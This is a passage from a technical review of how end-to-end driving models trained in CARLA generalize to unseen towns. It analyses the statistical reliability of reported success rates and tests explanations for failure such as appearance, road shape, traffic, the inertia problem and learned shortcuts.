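All routes were between 100 and 150 m long, and short routes make gaps between towns look small. If the chance of failure per metre is constant within a town, a success rate of p over 125 m becomes p^(L/125) over L metres. Over 360 m, the average length of the 2017 navigation routes in Town02, the model would succeed in about 97% of drives in Town05, 58% in Town02 and 33% in Town04. The gap between Town05 and Town04 would grow from 31 points to 64. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real failures probably cluster at difficult junctions. The results also come from a single training run, and a model from another run might do badly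 in different towns.

Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *InDRiVE*, returned to the original pair, with Town01 for training and Town02 for testing. Their model first learns without any reward for good driving. Several small networks predict what will happen next, and the model earns more reward where their predictions disagree, which leads it to explore situations it does not yet know well. The reward at each step is

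r = (1/d) Σᵢ Varₖ(pₖᵢ),

where pₖᵢ is network k's prediction for the i-th of the d = 1,024 numbers that describe the next moment, and Varₖ is the variance across the networks.

The researchers trained the model for 500,000 steps in Town01 with a curiosity reward based on disagreement, then froze it and tested it in Town02. They trained two other versions with different curiosity rewards, keeping the rest of the design and the number of steps the same. They concluded that the version rewarded for disagreement coped better with the change of town than the other two. They also reported robust collision avoidance in Town02 after 10,000 more training steps in Town01 with a reward that penalised crashes.

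These results can't be compared directly with the 46-point gap of 2017, because the *InDRiVE* model has a different task. It receives a picture in which each pixel's colour stands for a class such as road, building or vehicle, instead of an ordinary camera image. The new textures of Town02 therefore don't reach the model, and much of what made the town unfamiliar in 2017 is missing. The model also receives no turn commands and can slow down only by coasting.

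In an earlier paper on the method, *InDRiVE* (March 2025), the model did better in the new town than in the familiar one. Across three tasks, its success rate ranged from 66% to 96% in Town01 and from 83% to 100% in the unseen Town02. Town02 may have been easier for this model, since unfamiliar streets are unlikely to have improved its driving. Subtracting one town's score from the other's therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliarity with any difference in difficulty. Testing a second model in Town02 after training it there would help to separate the two. Similarly, some of the 31 points lost in Town04 in *CORAL* may reflect roads on which even a model trained in Town04 would often crash.

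## How far can a score on one unseen town be trusted?

A model that completes 40% of its drives in an unseen town might complete 30% or 50% if someone repeated the experiment. Chance affects such a score in four ways. The experimenter runs a limited number of drives. The model comes from one training run, and another training seed would have produced a different model. CARLA can produce different drives from the same settings. Finally, the experimenter tested the model in one town, and another might have been easier or harder.

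Running 1,000 more drives makes the score more precise for one model in one town, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary across training runs or towns. Measuring that variation requires training the model more than once and testing it in several towns.

### Too few drives

Treat each drive as a coin toss with an unknown probability of success. If the model succeeds in a share p of n drives, Wilson's formula, a standard one for percentages, gives the 95% interval

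(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Intervals calculated this way contain the true success rate in about 95% of experiments. For an observed rate of 40% they are wide:

| Drives | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 23% to 59% |
| 50 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 35% to 45% |

Halving the width of the score's confidence interval takes about four times as many drives, and drives are slow. In *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), CARLA scenarios took about 13 minutes each on average, so 100 would take almost 22 hours.

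It is unclear which row of the table applies to the 2017 results. The stated 25 drives per condition would make every percentage a multiple of 4, but only 16 of the 48 percentages that Dosovitskiy and colleagues report are. The developers later released benchmark code that explains most of the mismatch. According to CARLA's documentation, each task has 25 pairs of start and goal points, and the program repeats all 25 in each of six weathers, which makes 100 drives in the four training weathers and 50 in the two test weathers.

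In new weather, all 16 percentages for imitation and reinforcement learning are even, as they must be when each comes from 50 drives. The modular pipeline's 95%, 89% and 47% in the same weather are odd, so the researchers must have run or counted some of its drives differently.

A hundred drives over 25 routes contain less information than 100 drives over different routes. A model that misses a certain junction in sunshine will probably miss it in rain too. If each route appears m times and ρ is the correlation between drives on the same route, n drives are worth about

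n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With four weathers and a correlation of 0.5, 100 drives are worth 40, and the interval around 40% widens to between 26% and 55%.

The main finding of 2017 still holds, because the imitation network's 46-point gap in navigation is too large for a shortage of drives to explain. The 95% margin on that gap is about 12 points with 100 independent drives per town, and about 24 points with 25.

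Measures that count rare events need far more driving. When the CARLA team retested the 2017 imitation network in 2018, the network drove an average of 50.0 km in Town01 between excursions into the opposite lane, with a standard deviation of 23.6 km over three runs. In Town02 the average was 2.6 km, with a standard deviation of 0.1 km. A better model makes fewer mistakes to count, so longer average distances are less certain.

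*MOVER* (2026) has a similar example from open-loop testing. Two versions of a driving model were responsible for 29 and 18 collisions among 15,357 predicted positions. The second count is more than a third lower, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. That percentage is too low, because it was calculated as if the collisions were independent, and successive predictions often come from the same scene.

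### The same drive with two results

In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed. Two of the runs used identical commands. The five runs produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2, so an average would match neither. The runs were identical until a collision, after which the physics engine calculated different motions.

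Pedestrians are another cause of variation between runs. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, they move randomly in CARLA even with a fixed seed. CARLA's *Benchmarking your Agent* recommends fixed time steps to make results "more or less reproducible".

Simulators can avoid this noise. When Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, repeated runs matched bit for bit. In CARLA, they treat every run as one random draw, test each situation with several seeds and report an interval. The noise matters less when the car's behaviour is clear-cut. For example, their rule-based driver stopped trying to pass between two parked cars at the same gap width with all three seeds.

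Scores may vary more between runs in an unfamiliar town, because when a car often comes close to crashing, small differences have more chances to change the result. This fits the 2018 results, in which the imitation network's standard deviation between runs was larger in Town02 than in Town01 in six of eight comparisons with the same task and weather. The lower success rates in Town02 could also explain the larger deviations, because percentages near 50% vary more than those near 100%.

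Repeated runs on the same routes can understate how much a score would change on other routes. The network's 61% success rate in Town02 had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs, but fresh sets of 100 independent drives would vary by about 5 points at that rate. The reruns probably varied less because they used the same 25 pairs of points each time. Their small spread shows that the simulator added little noise in this case, but another 25 routes could still have given a quite different percentage.

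### Another training run

Two networks with the same design and the same data can drive differently because training starts from random values and goes through the data in random order. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* lists unstable training among the weaknesses of imitation learning. Measuring this variation requires training the model again, which often takes much more computing than testing it again.

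*Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) repeated both steps. It used the LAV benchmark, which keeps Town02 and Town05 out of the training data. The researchers trained each version of their model with three seeds and evaluated every trained model nine times. Averaging 27 evaluations sounds thorough, but the nine repetitions reduce only the variation between tests. With S training runs and R tests of each, the variance of the average is

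σ²_training / S + σ²_test / (S × R).

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 5 points between training runs and 5 points between tests of the same network. With three training runs and nine tests of each, the average score has a standard error of 3.0 points. Unlimited testing of the same three networks would only reduce it to 2.9, while nine training runs with three tests each, again 27 evaluations, would reduce it to 1.9.

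Khanzada and Kwon trained each of their models with five seeds and calculated the interval from the five success rates. They used Student's t formula,

x̄ ± t × s / √n,

where x̄ is the mean, s the standard deviation and n the number of seeds. The factor t allows for the uncertainty of a standard deviation estimated from so few values, and for n = 5 it is 2.776. Their best method succeeded in 36.6% of drives in Town03, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, which gives an interval of 30.5% to 42.7%. In Town04 it succeeded in 85.6%, with an interval of 84.0% to 87.2%.

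These percentages also don't quite fit the stated number of drives. Five models with 60 drives each make 300 drives per town, so an average success rate must be a multiple of a third of a percentage point. The 29.5% reported for another method in Town03 is halfway between the two nearest possible values, 29.3% and 29.7%. The difference is tiny, but the intervals may be based on a different set of drives from the one described.

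### One model scoring between 5 and 35

In 2022, Klingner and colleagues examined how a model's score changes during training. The model, TransFuser, combines a camera image with LiDAR data and predicts the next four points of the car's path. It learned from a hand-written driving program that had privileged information. The researchers trained it for 50 passes through the data and, after every fifth pass, tested a saved version, called a checkpoint, on the ten long routes through Town05.

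Within a single training run, the driving score in Town05 swung between about 5 and 35 and had not settled by the end. The researchers saw the same behaviour in all their experiments. The final checkpoints of four training runs scored 8.9, 26.3, 17.5 and 15.8. The runs that scored 26.3 and 17.5 used the same 167,000 images and differed only in their random seed.

A developer therefore has to choose a checkpoint without looking at the test town. Klingner and colleagues compared sets of validation routes in familiar towns. For each set, they calculated the correlation between the validation score and the Town05 score across the checkpoints. They also recorded how well the checkpoint with the best validation score drove in Town05. The last column below shows that result, averaged over the four training runs.

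| Validation method | Hours per checkpoint | Correlation with Town05 score in each training run | Mean Town05 score of chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 tiny routes | 5 | 0.26, 0.68, 0.30, −0.02 | 21.5 |
| 22 short routes | 5 | 0.22, 0.71, 0.73, 0.65 | 23.0 |
| 11 short routes | 2.5 | 0.03, 0.73, 0.76, 0.51 | 22.9 |
| 12 long routes | 5 | 0.79, 0.06, 0.79, 0.39 | 27.1 |
| 6 long routes | 2.5 | 0.22, −0.14, 0.70, 0.33 | 15.6 |
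| Lowest prediction error on recordings | – | – | 17.5 |
| Last checkpoint, no validation | – | – | 17.1 |

Tiny routes were poor predictors, probably because most contain one easy turn or junction and nearly every checkpoint does well on them. Long routes resemble the test more closely, but with only six of them, a single blocked car can change the average substantially. The researchers recommended many long routes for teams with plenty of computing power, and a medium-sized set of short routes for everyone else.

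That advice rests on little evidence, because each correlation comes from only about ten checkpoints. With ten points, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.32 to 0.95, and a correlation below about 0.63 can't be distinguished from zero. The 12 long routes gave both 0.79 and 0.06, and the difference could be due to chance.

Simulator noise also affected the choice of checkpoint. When the researchers repeated the validation on the 22 short routes with a new seed, they selected a different checkpoint for the model trained on the most data. The model's Town05 score fell from 26.7 to 20.5 without any retraining.

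They then used short routes to choose checkpoints for three amounts of training data, and tested each chosen model three times:

| Training images | Driving score in Town05 | Share of route completed | Average penalty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16.8 ± 4.6 | 91% | 0.18 |
| 167,000 | 28.8 ± 2.6 | 81% | 0.37 |
| 228,000 | 32.2 ± 4.8 | 79% | 0.44 |
| The programmed driver | 46.8 ± 7.2 | 83% | 0.60 |

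The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the three tests. The model trained on the most data committed fewer infractions but completed less of each route. It scored 15.4 points higher than the model trained on the least data, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 26 points, so noise between tests is unlikely to explain the difference. The last increase, from 28.8 to 32.2, is well within that noise. Neither comparison accounts for variation between training seeds, because each row describes a single trained network.

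The programmed driver scored only 46.8 despite its privileged information. It got stuck, hit other vehicles and ran red lights, and the model learned from recordings of that driving. Klingner and colleagues treat the programmed driver's score as an upper limit for the model. The limit isn't strict, because the model can average out some of the programmed driver's occasional mistakes. But it can't learn from these recordings how to get out of situations in which the programmed driver always fails.

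The programmed driver that taught the model did not learn to drive from images of any town, so unfamiliar scenery can't explain its low score in Town05. Much of the gap between the model's 32.2 and a perfect 100 therefore reflects hard routes and a flawed teacher. The model scored about 15 points below its teacher, and some of that gap might have appeared in a familiar town as well.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test score

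Scores swing between 5 and 35. If researchers tested every checkpoint in Town05 and published the best score, it would be too high for two reasons.

Luck can inflate a published score when it is the highest of several checkpoints' scores. Suppose ten checkpoints all drive equally well, with a true score of 28 and a standard deviation of 4.8 points between tests. The highest of their ten scores would on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 35. Testing the chosen checkpoint again and publishing the new score would remove this error.

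The other reason applies even without noise. Some checkpoints happen to suit Town05's junctions better than others, and choosing the one that scores best there uses information from Town05 to build the final model. The town is then no longer held out, even if none of its images appeared in the training data. The problem will show up only in a town that played no part in the choice, because the chosen checkpoint will also suit new drives in Town05.

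Khanzada and Kwon avoided this by testing each checkpoint on 20 drives in the training towns and keeping the one with the highest success rate. Klingner and colleagues looked at the Town05 scores of all their checkpoints, but they did so to compare validation methods. Anyone who follows their advice and then tests in Town05 is still using a little information from the test town, because they used Town05 to find out which validation routes work best.

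### Two towns are a sample of two

Khanzada and Kwon report success rates of 36.6% in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04. Their intervals, about 6 points either side in Town03 and under 2 in Town04, cover the variation expected from retraining the same model and testing it in the same towns. The 49-point gap between the towns is much larger, so the town matters far more here than the training seed.

To estimate how the method would do in an average new town, the towns have to be the sample. There are two values, with a mean of 61.1% and a standard deviation of 34.6 points. For n = 2 the factor t is 12.706, so the half-width of the 95% interval is

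12.706 × 34.6 / √2 ≈ 311 points.

The interval runs from −250% to 372%. That includes every possible success rate, so the results from these two towns don't narrow the range for the average at all. More drives or training seeds would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the difference between the towns. With only one test town, we couldn't calculate an interval, because a standard deviation requires at least two values.

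Testing in seven towns gives a usable estimate. Saleem and Kim's model averaged 87% in its seven unseen towns, and the same formula gives an interval of about 77% to 98% for the average score across new towns. The prediction for a single new town is wider, from about 58% to the maximum of 100%, because it must also allow for the spread between towns. If they had tested in only two of the seven, their average could have been between 73% and 97.5%, depending on the pair.

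These calculations assume that the towns are a random sample from a larger population. CARLA's towns aren't, because its developers built a small number of maps and made them deliberately different, so it isn't clear what an "average new town" would be. The t formula also assumes roughly bell-shaped variation, which is a poor fit for percentages close to 100. The 311 points are best read as a sign that scores from two towns give almost no information about a third.

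A score can't simply be corrected for the difficulty of its town, because difficulty depends on the model and the routes. Town04 was much easier than the other town in Khanzada and Kwon's tests, but it was the hardest of all eight towns for Saleem and Kim's model. Town03 was fairly easy for that model.

### Comparing two methods in the same towns

Most studies compare two methods, which takes less evidence than estimating how well either one drives in unseen towns generally. If both methods drive in the same towns, on the same routes and with the same seeds, a hard town lowers both scores, and much of its effect cancels out when they are compared. *MOVER* pairs its closed-loop tests in this way, with three training seeds and 220 routes for each.

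Khanzada and Kwon's results in Town04 show the benefit of comparing methods seed by seed. Their method scored 85.6% and its closest rival 82.5%, with overlapping intervals. Treating the five models of each method as unrelated gives an interval of about −0.1 to 6.3 for the 3.1-point difference. Khanzada and Kwon instead subtracted the scores for each seed and obtained an interval of 1.3 to 4.9, which excludes zero.

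The town also matters much less in this comparison. The study's method gained 7.1 points in Town03 and 5.6 in Town04 over a version that used only image augmentation. The gains differ by only 1.5 points, even though the success rates in the two towns differ by 49. So the study can support the claim that its method is better in these two towns, under these conditions, without estimating the method's success rate anywhere else.

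The sample is small again if the claim is extended to other towns, because there are only two towns to generalize from. Treating the gains of 7.1 and 5.6 points as two draws gives an average gain of 6.4, with an interval of about −3 to 16. Against the rival that came closest in Town04, the gains were 8.3 and 3.1 points, and the interval runs from about −27 to 39. Both intervals include zero, so a third town could reverse either result.

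Counting wins gives a rough idea of how many towns are needed to claim that one method is better than another. If two methods were equally good and the result in each town were a fair coin toss, one or the other would win both towns in a two-town test half the time. The chance that one method wins every town is about 6% with five towns and 3% with six.

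## Why do models fail in a new town?

A new town changes many things, so a lower score there can have several causes. The streets and buildings may look so different that the model can't find the edge of the road. The model may find the road but not have been trained on bends or junctions of that shape. Other cars and pedestrians may create situations it can't handle. Signs and traffic lights may differ; some CARLA towns have European-style lights and others have American-style ones. The model may also have learned a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right action in the training data but wasn't the reason for it, such as a certain house front just before a bend.

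Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the failure to their models having trained in only one town, which is compatible with all of these explanations. Researchers would need to change one thing at a time to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Test | Expected result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Put new textures on unchanged roads | The score falls |
| Road shape | Change the roads for a model whose input contains no textures | The score falls |
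| Traffic | Remove all other road users | The gap between towns closes |
| Signs and lights | Change only the signs and lights | The model breaks more rules |
| Shortcuts | Move or remove the suspected cue while the right action stays the same | The model's action changes |

Failures caused by shortcuts overlap with failures caused by changes in appearance. A network that steers by house fronts will fail when someone repaints the houses, and a network that looks for the kerb will fail if it can't recognise one in a different colour.

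Testing a model on all four combinations of two towns' roads and appearances would separate the effect of appearance from that of road shape. Suppose town 1 is the training town, town 2 is new, and S(r, a) is the success rate on the roads of town r with the appearance of town a. A new appearance lowers the success rate by S(1, 1) − S(1, 2), and new roads lower it by S(1, 1) − S(2, 1). If these two drops don't add up to the total drop, S(1, 1) − S(2, 2), then appearance and road shape interact, for example because unfamiliar shadows hide the kerb only on bends. An ordinary town split measures only S(1, 1) and S(2, 2), so it can't separate the two effects.

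### The NoCrash experiment

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* introduced the NoCrash benchmark in 2019 to test how models react to other road users. It has one task with empty streets, one with regular traffic and one with dense traffic. All three use the same 25 pairs of start and goal points, in the same two towns and six weather conditions.

Unlike in the 2017 benchmark, any collision above a fixed force ends the drive and counts as a failure. Running a red light does not end the drive unless it leads to such a collision.

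CILRS, the study's imitation-learning model, learned from 10 hours of automated driving in Town01. Its success rates were:

| Traffic | Town01, training weather | Town01, new weather | Town02, training weather | Town02, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97% | 96% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 83% | 77% | 49% | 56% |
| Dense | 42% | 47% | 23% | 24% |

The researchers emphasised the effect of traffic. Going from empty streets to dense traffic lowered scores by 55 points in the training conditions and by 66 points in a new town with new weather. On empty streets, changing both the town and the weather lowered scores by only 7 points.

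The drop in performance under new conditions also grew with traffic. When both town and weather changed, CILRS's score fell by 7% on empty streets, 33% in regular traffic and 43% in dense traffic, relative to its score in the training conditions. This suggests that a model has more trouble with other cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

But the pattern depends heavily on the weather. When only the town changed, the losses were 32%, 41% and 45%, a much smaller increase. If traffic and the new town caused failures independently, their effects would multiply, and CILRS would complete 83% × 66/97 = 56% of drives in regular traffic in Town02. It completed 49%, so in the training weather, independent effects can explain most of the loss in regular traffic.

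The way drives ended gives more detail. These figures are for the training weather:

| Traffic | Town | Success | Hit a pedestrian | Hit a vehicle | Hit a fixed object or ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Town01 | 83% | 4% | 8% | 5% |
| | Town02 | 50% | 8% | 8% | 34% |
| Dense | Town01 | 43% | 24% | 18% | 15% |
| | Town02 | 23% | 15% | 39% | 23% |

(The study's main table drops decimals, so a few scores differ by a point.)

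In regular traffic, CILRS hit vehicles no more often in the new town than in the training town. Nearly all the extra failures were time-outs or collisions with fixed objects, which also happened on empty streets. In dense traffic, it hit vehicles twice as often in the new town. These counts may understate the problem with traffic, because a drive ends at its first failure and a car that hits a wall early never reaches the traffic further on.

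Some failures in dense traffic may not be the model's fault. In *Exploring Data Aggregation in Policy Learning for Vision-based Urban Autonomous Driving*, Prakash, Behl and colleagues (2020) tested an automated driver with privileged information in dense traffic in Town02. It succeeded more often when it ignored traffic lights than when it obeyed them, because waiting at red lights used up its time. Other cars also sometimes blocked the lane completely.

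### Changing the appearance but not the roads

Weather in CARLA changes the camera image but not the roads or the car's grip. On empty streets in Town02, CILRS did 24 points better in new weather than in the training weather. The bends and junctions were identical, so road shape alone can't explain the difference.

Comparing the towns in the same weather also suggests that the shapes of Town02's streets weren't enough to make CILRS fail. Its score fell by 31 points from the training town to Town02 in the training weather, but by only 6 in the new weather. Street shapes alone should have made it fail in both.

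Prakash and colleagues tested two models in dense traffic in all 14 of the simulator's weathers. One was their own version of CILRS. They had retrained the other on critical situations from its own driving, such as those that call for hard braking. Grouping their results by sky gives these success rates:

| Sky | CILRS, Town01 | CILRS, Town02 | Retrained model, Town01 | Retrained model, Town02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
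| Clear, dry or wet road | 45% | 23% | 70% | 29% |
| Cloudy, no rain | 47% | 39% | 62% | 61% |
| Rain | 33% | 16% | 51% | 27% |

In cloudy weather, the retrained model drove as well in the new town as in the old one. In clear weather, it scored 41 points lower in the new town, even though its training data included three of the four clear weathers and none of the cloudy ones. This fits the idea that the unfamiliar shadows of Town02's buildings make the models drive worse.

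Performance also dropped a lot in the new town when it rained, so shadows can't be the only problem. In moderate rain at sunset, the retrained model completed 14 of 25 drives in Town01 and none in Town02. Prakash and colleagues attributed the failures in that weather to excessive shadows, glare and reflections of buildings in puddles.

The researchers didn't group the weathers by sky, and choosing a grouping after seeing the results can exaggerate a difference. With 100 drives per town for each of the two dry groups, chance could explain why CILRS lost more under a clear sky than under cloud. The retrained model's difference is too large to be explained by chance.

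Training experiments can also show how much appearance matters. Khanzada and Kwon's data augmentation taught their model nothing about new road shapes, but it raised the model's success rate from 5.3% to 29.5% in unseen Town03 and from 33.4% to 80.0% in unseen Town04. The drives included no other traffic, so traffic can't have caused the original failures. Even with augmentation, the model failed on about 70% of drives in Town03, and some of these failures may come from road shape.

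### Changing the roads for a model that sees no textures

A model can fail in a new town even when the town's textures play no part. Saleem and Kim's model, which has no camera, dropped from 99% in its training town to 68% in Town04, with no traffic on the road. The main remaining differences between the towns are the shape of the roads and the position of obstacles.

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) replaced images with exact object labels. Their model receives the position and type of every nearby car, pedestrian, obstacle, traffic light and stop sign, along with a simple overhead drawing of the roads. They trained it with and without data from Town13 and tested both versions there on 20 routes averaging 12.4 km. They used a normalised driving score, which corrects for the ordinary score's tendency to fall on long routes.

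| Model | Trained with Town13 | Trained without Town13 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlanT 2.0*, exact labels | 28.6 | 13.4 | 53% |
| TransFuser++, camera and LiDAR | 4.9 | 2.1 | 57% |

The model with exact labels lost more than half its score in the new town, even though unfamiliar textures could not affect it. The 95% interval for the drop is roughly 9 to 22 points, based on three training seeds for each version. The sensor-based model lost a similar share, but its scores are too low for the comparison to mean much.

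This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of road shape either. Town13 supplied almost 40% of the original training data, and Gerstenecker and colleagues replaced it by repeating examples from the other towns. The second version therefore trained on less varied driving as well as fewer towns, and the researchers name the reduced variety as a possible cause of the drop.

Other recent results suggest that road shape matters, but they don't prove it because other things changed at the same time. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), three models trained in the small Town02 completed on average only 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of drives in four other towns. All three had the most trouble with the motorway in Town04 and the multi-level roads in Town05, but the scenery there was also new.

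Success in a new town can be just as hard to explain as failure. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a model trained on the two-lane streets of Town01 and Town02 drove along a curved multi-lane road in an unseen town. It may have learned to respond to the road ahead in any town, or it may have followed the planned path, which it receives as privileged information and which is available on any map. The researchers say that distinguishing between these explanations requires removing inputs one at a time. They describe the drive as an observation because they have not yet measured it systematically.

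*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports nearly perfect NoCrash results in both towns. The researchers presume their simpler input was the reason, but they also trained their model differently from CILRS.

### Traffic lights

The 2019 study counted how often CILRS ran red lights on otherwise empty streets. The 2017 imitation network serves as a baseline because its training data contained no examples of stopping at red lights.

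| Model | Town01, training weather | Town02, new weather |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 imitation network | 83% | 82% |
| CILRS, 10 hours of data | 47% | 64% |
| CILRS, 100 hours of data | 27% | 78% |

The 100-hour version learned to stop at most red lights in Town01, but in Town02 it ran almost as many red lights as a network that had never learned to stop for them.

The models may have had trouble recognising the traffic lights. Saleem and Kim's model, which is given the state of the lights, ran red lights about as often in its training town as elsewhere. But the two models differ in many other ways, and the 2019 test changed the weather along with the town. Running red lights also can't explain the lower success rates on empty streets, because it doesn't end a NoCrash drive.

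### More data from the same town

The researchers recorded more than 400 hours of automated driving in Town01 and kept 100 hours after filtering. They then trained four CILRS models on each of four amounts of this data: 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours. The models trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions, especially in dense traffic and in new surroundings.

Town01 has only 2.9 km of road. At an average speed of 20 km/h, 100 hours of driving would cover 2,000 km, almost 700 times that length, so the extra 90 hours contained few new places. The models also reacted better to the car types and colours that were more common in the data.

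The appendix gives results for one model trained on 10 hours of data and one trained on 100 hours. In this pair, the extra data hurt performance mainly when both the town and the weather were new. In Town02 with the training weather, the 10-hour and 100-hour models succeeded about equally often, at 50% and 49% in regular traffic and 23% and 21% in dense traffic. With new weather as well, the 100-hour model was clearly worse, at 43% against 57% in regular traffic and 13% against 25% in dense traffic.

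The result also depends on how training starts. These models began with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among models that started from random values instead, those trained on 100 hours of driving were the best overall, though still worse than models with ImageNet training and less driving data. So 10 hours is not always the best amount.

### The inertia problem

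Many of the failed drives ended with the car standing still for no good reason. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and it develops as follows:

1. In the training data, the automated driver stops at a red light and waits.
2. The simulator stores ten examples per second. A 20-second wait produces 200 examples with zero speed and no throttle, and perhaps five in which the car is barely moving but the driver has pressed the throttle.
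3. The rule "if the car is stationary, don't accelerate" is then right in 200 of 205 examples. Speed is a single number in the network's input, while the traffic light is a few pixels in a small image, so the rule is easy to learn.
4. During a test, the car slows down or stops for any reason.
5. The network receives a speed of zero and applies no throttle. The speed stays at zero, so the same thing happens at the next step, and the car may wait until the time runs out.

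Causal confusion occurs when a model mistakes something that accompanies an action for its cause. For example, a red light causes both a car's low speed and its lack of throttle, but a model may treat the low speed as the reason not to accelerate. Recordings of good driving rarely show the red light without the low speed, or the reverse, so a low prediction error doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

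The researchers attributed a failure to inertia if the model had not applied the throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit. The share of such failures increased with the amount of training data. This is surprising at first, because 100 hours of driving should contain about the same proportion of waiting as 10 hours, so the link between low speed and no throttle should be no stronger.

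Their explanation is that variety grows more slowly than the number of routine examples. The extra hours add thousands of waits at the same lights but few new reasons to start moving. A network might also learn to set off at these particular lights by recognising their surroundings. In a new town it would lose that cue and have only the speed rule. This would explain why the 100-hour model ran out of time on 42% of drives in empty Town02 in new weather, but the study did not test whether networks rely on such cues.

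Better evidence comes from training CILRS to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to use visual signs of whether the car should be moving. Speed prediction raised its success rate in empty Town02 from 60% to 66% in the training weather and from 66% to 90% in new weather. It reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it.

### The same data with different seeds

Two models can fail for different reasons even if their training data is the same. The researchers tested two versions of CILRS that differed only in their training seed, using dense traffic in a new town with new weather. One pressed the throttle harder and crashed into more vehicles. The other often stopped when there was no hazard, and more of its drives ran out of time. Someone who examined only one of these models might blame traffic or inertia, depending on which one they examined.

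They also trained the model 12 times and measured how much its success rate varied:

| Traffic | Starting from random values | Starting from ImageNet training |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 23% | 4% |
| Regular | 26% | 12% |
| Dense | 42% | 38% |

The study labels these figures "variance" but describes them as the amount by which the success rate can change, so they are not statistical variances. ImageNet training made the results much more stable on empty streets but hardly more stable in dense traffic. Any explanation based on a single model's dense-traffic score is therefore weak. For the same reason, Prakash and colleagues criticised the common practice of reporting only the best seed.

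### Shortcuts in current models

Models still learn shortcuts. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues edited the model's input and observed how its planned path changed. Normally, roadworks block the car's lane and the model steers round them. The model still swerved when the researchers moved the roadworks to the opposite lane or the side of the road. When they removed the cones but left the warning sign in place, the model planned to drive straight into the sign. It had learned to react to the cones, regardless of whether anything blocked its way.

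They also moved the car closer to the obstacle. The model then needed to change lanes more sharply, but it planned its usual gentle curve and would have crashed. The automated driver that taught it always changed lanes in much the same way, so the training data contained few sharper manoeuvres.

*Fail2Drive*, a later test by Gerstenecker and colleagues, found that this model lost more of its score in new situations than any of the six sensor-based models did, so exact labels do not prevent shortcuts.

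*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes causal confusion as a persistent challenge in imitation learning. Some newer driving models use vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together, and score better in closed-loop tests. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether these newer models understand traffic better or have learned new shortcuts from the language, and standard driving scores can't distinguish the two.

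However, the roadworks experiment does not explain why models do worse in a new town. A model that reacts to cones will react to them in every town, rightly or wrongly. Only a shortcut tied to a place, such as a particular house or shadow, would stop working when the town changes.

### Direct evidence and inference

Appearance is the cause of failure with the strongest direct evidence for camera-based models, because their drop in performance in the same new town changes with the lighting. There is direct evidence for road shape from models without cameras, but nobody has shown how much of the drop it causes in camera-based models. Traffic clearly lowers scores in every town, but the evidence that it lowers them more in new towns is weaker, because that effect depends on the weather and the training seed.

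The evidence for the other two explanations is less direct. Models ran more red lights in a new town and new weather, but the lights' appearance or position is only an inferred cause. Experiments have shown that models use shortcuts, but the main evidence that place-specific shortcuts make them perform worse in a new town is that this would fit the other results. Giving Town01's streets the appearance of Town02 would test this claim more directly, and the image-restyling tool in CARLA's 2025 release might make that possible without rebuilding the map.

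## What makes models drive better in new towns?

If a model fails in a new town because it has only driven in one, the obvious remedy is to train it in more towns. Some researchers have instead kept the same few towns and changed the model's teacher or the features it extracts from its input.

### Training in three towns instead of one

In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained one model in a single town and another in three. Some towns have European-style traffic lights, while others have American-style ones, which are much harder to detect in a camera image because they stand on the far side of the junction.

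The researchers trained the model in two phases. They first trained an image network to sort the pixels of camera images into classes such as road, pavement and moving obstacle, and to recognise the state of traffic lights. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train only the layers that set steering and speed from its output. They split the training because a reward is too weak a signal to train a large image network. Models trained only on the reward crossed fewer than 10% of intersections.

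Each test drive led through ten intersections in a row, and the score is the average share of them that the car crossed:

| Towns used for reinforcement learning | Unseen European-style town | Unseen American-style town |
|---|---|---|
| Town05 (American) | 2.4% | 42.6% |
| Town02 (European), Town04 and Town05 (American) | 58.4% | 36.2% |

Training in the two extra towns raised the model's score by 56 points in the European-style town and not at all in the American-style one. Town02 had a kind of junction the model had never driven through. Town04, a second American-style town, brought no measurable benefit. In this experiment, training in the right type of town mattered more than the number of towns.

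The drop from 42.6% to 36.2% means little, because six runs of a similar model had a standard deviation of 8 points halfway through training. A drive through ten intersections also magnifies small differences, because a car that leaves the road at the second intersection can't cross the other eight. If all intersections were equally hard, the two American scores would correspond to crossing 84% and 80% of the intersections the car attempted, and the two European scores to 19% and 90%.

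The comparison has other flaws. The three-town model trained for 50 million steps and the single-town model for 20 million, though longer training alone probably doesn't explain the European result, since the American score did not rise with it. The single-town model's image network was also trained on about a million images, most of them from Town05 and Town02. The network had therefore already learned from European-style streets, but the car still failed on them, which suggests that the layers controlling the car need varied training too.

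### Maps from an algorithm

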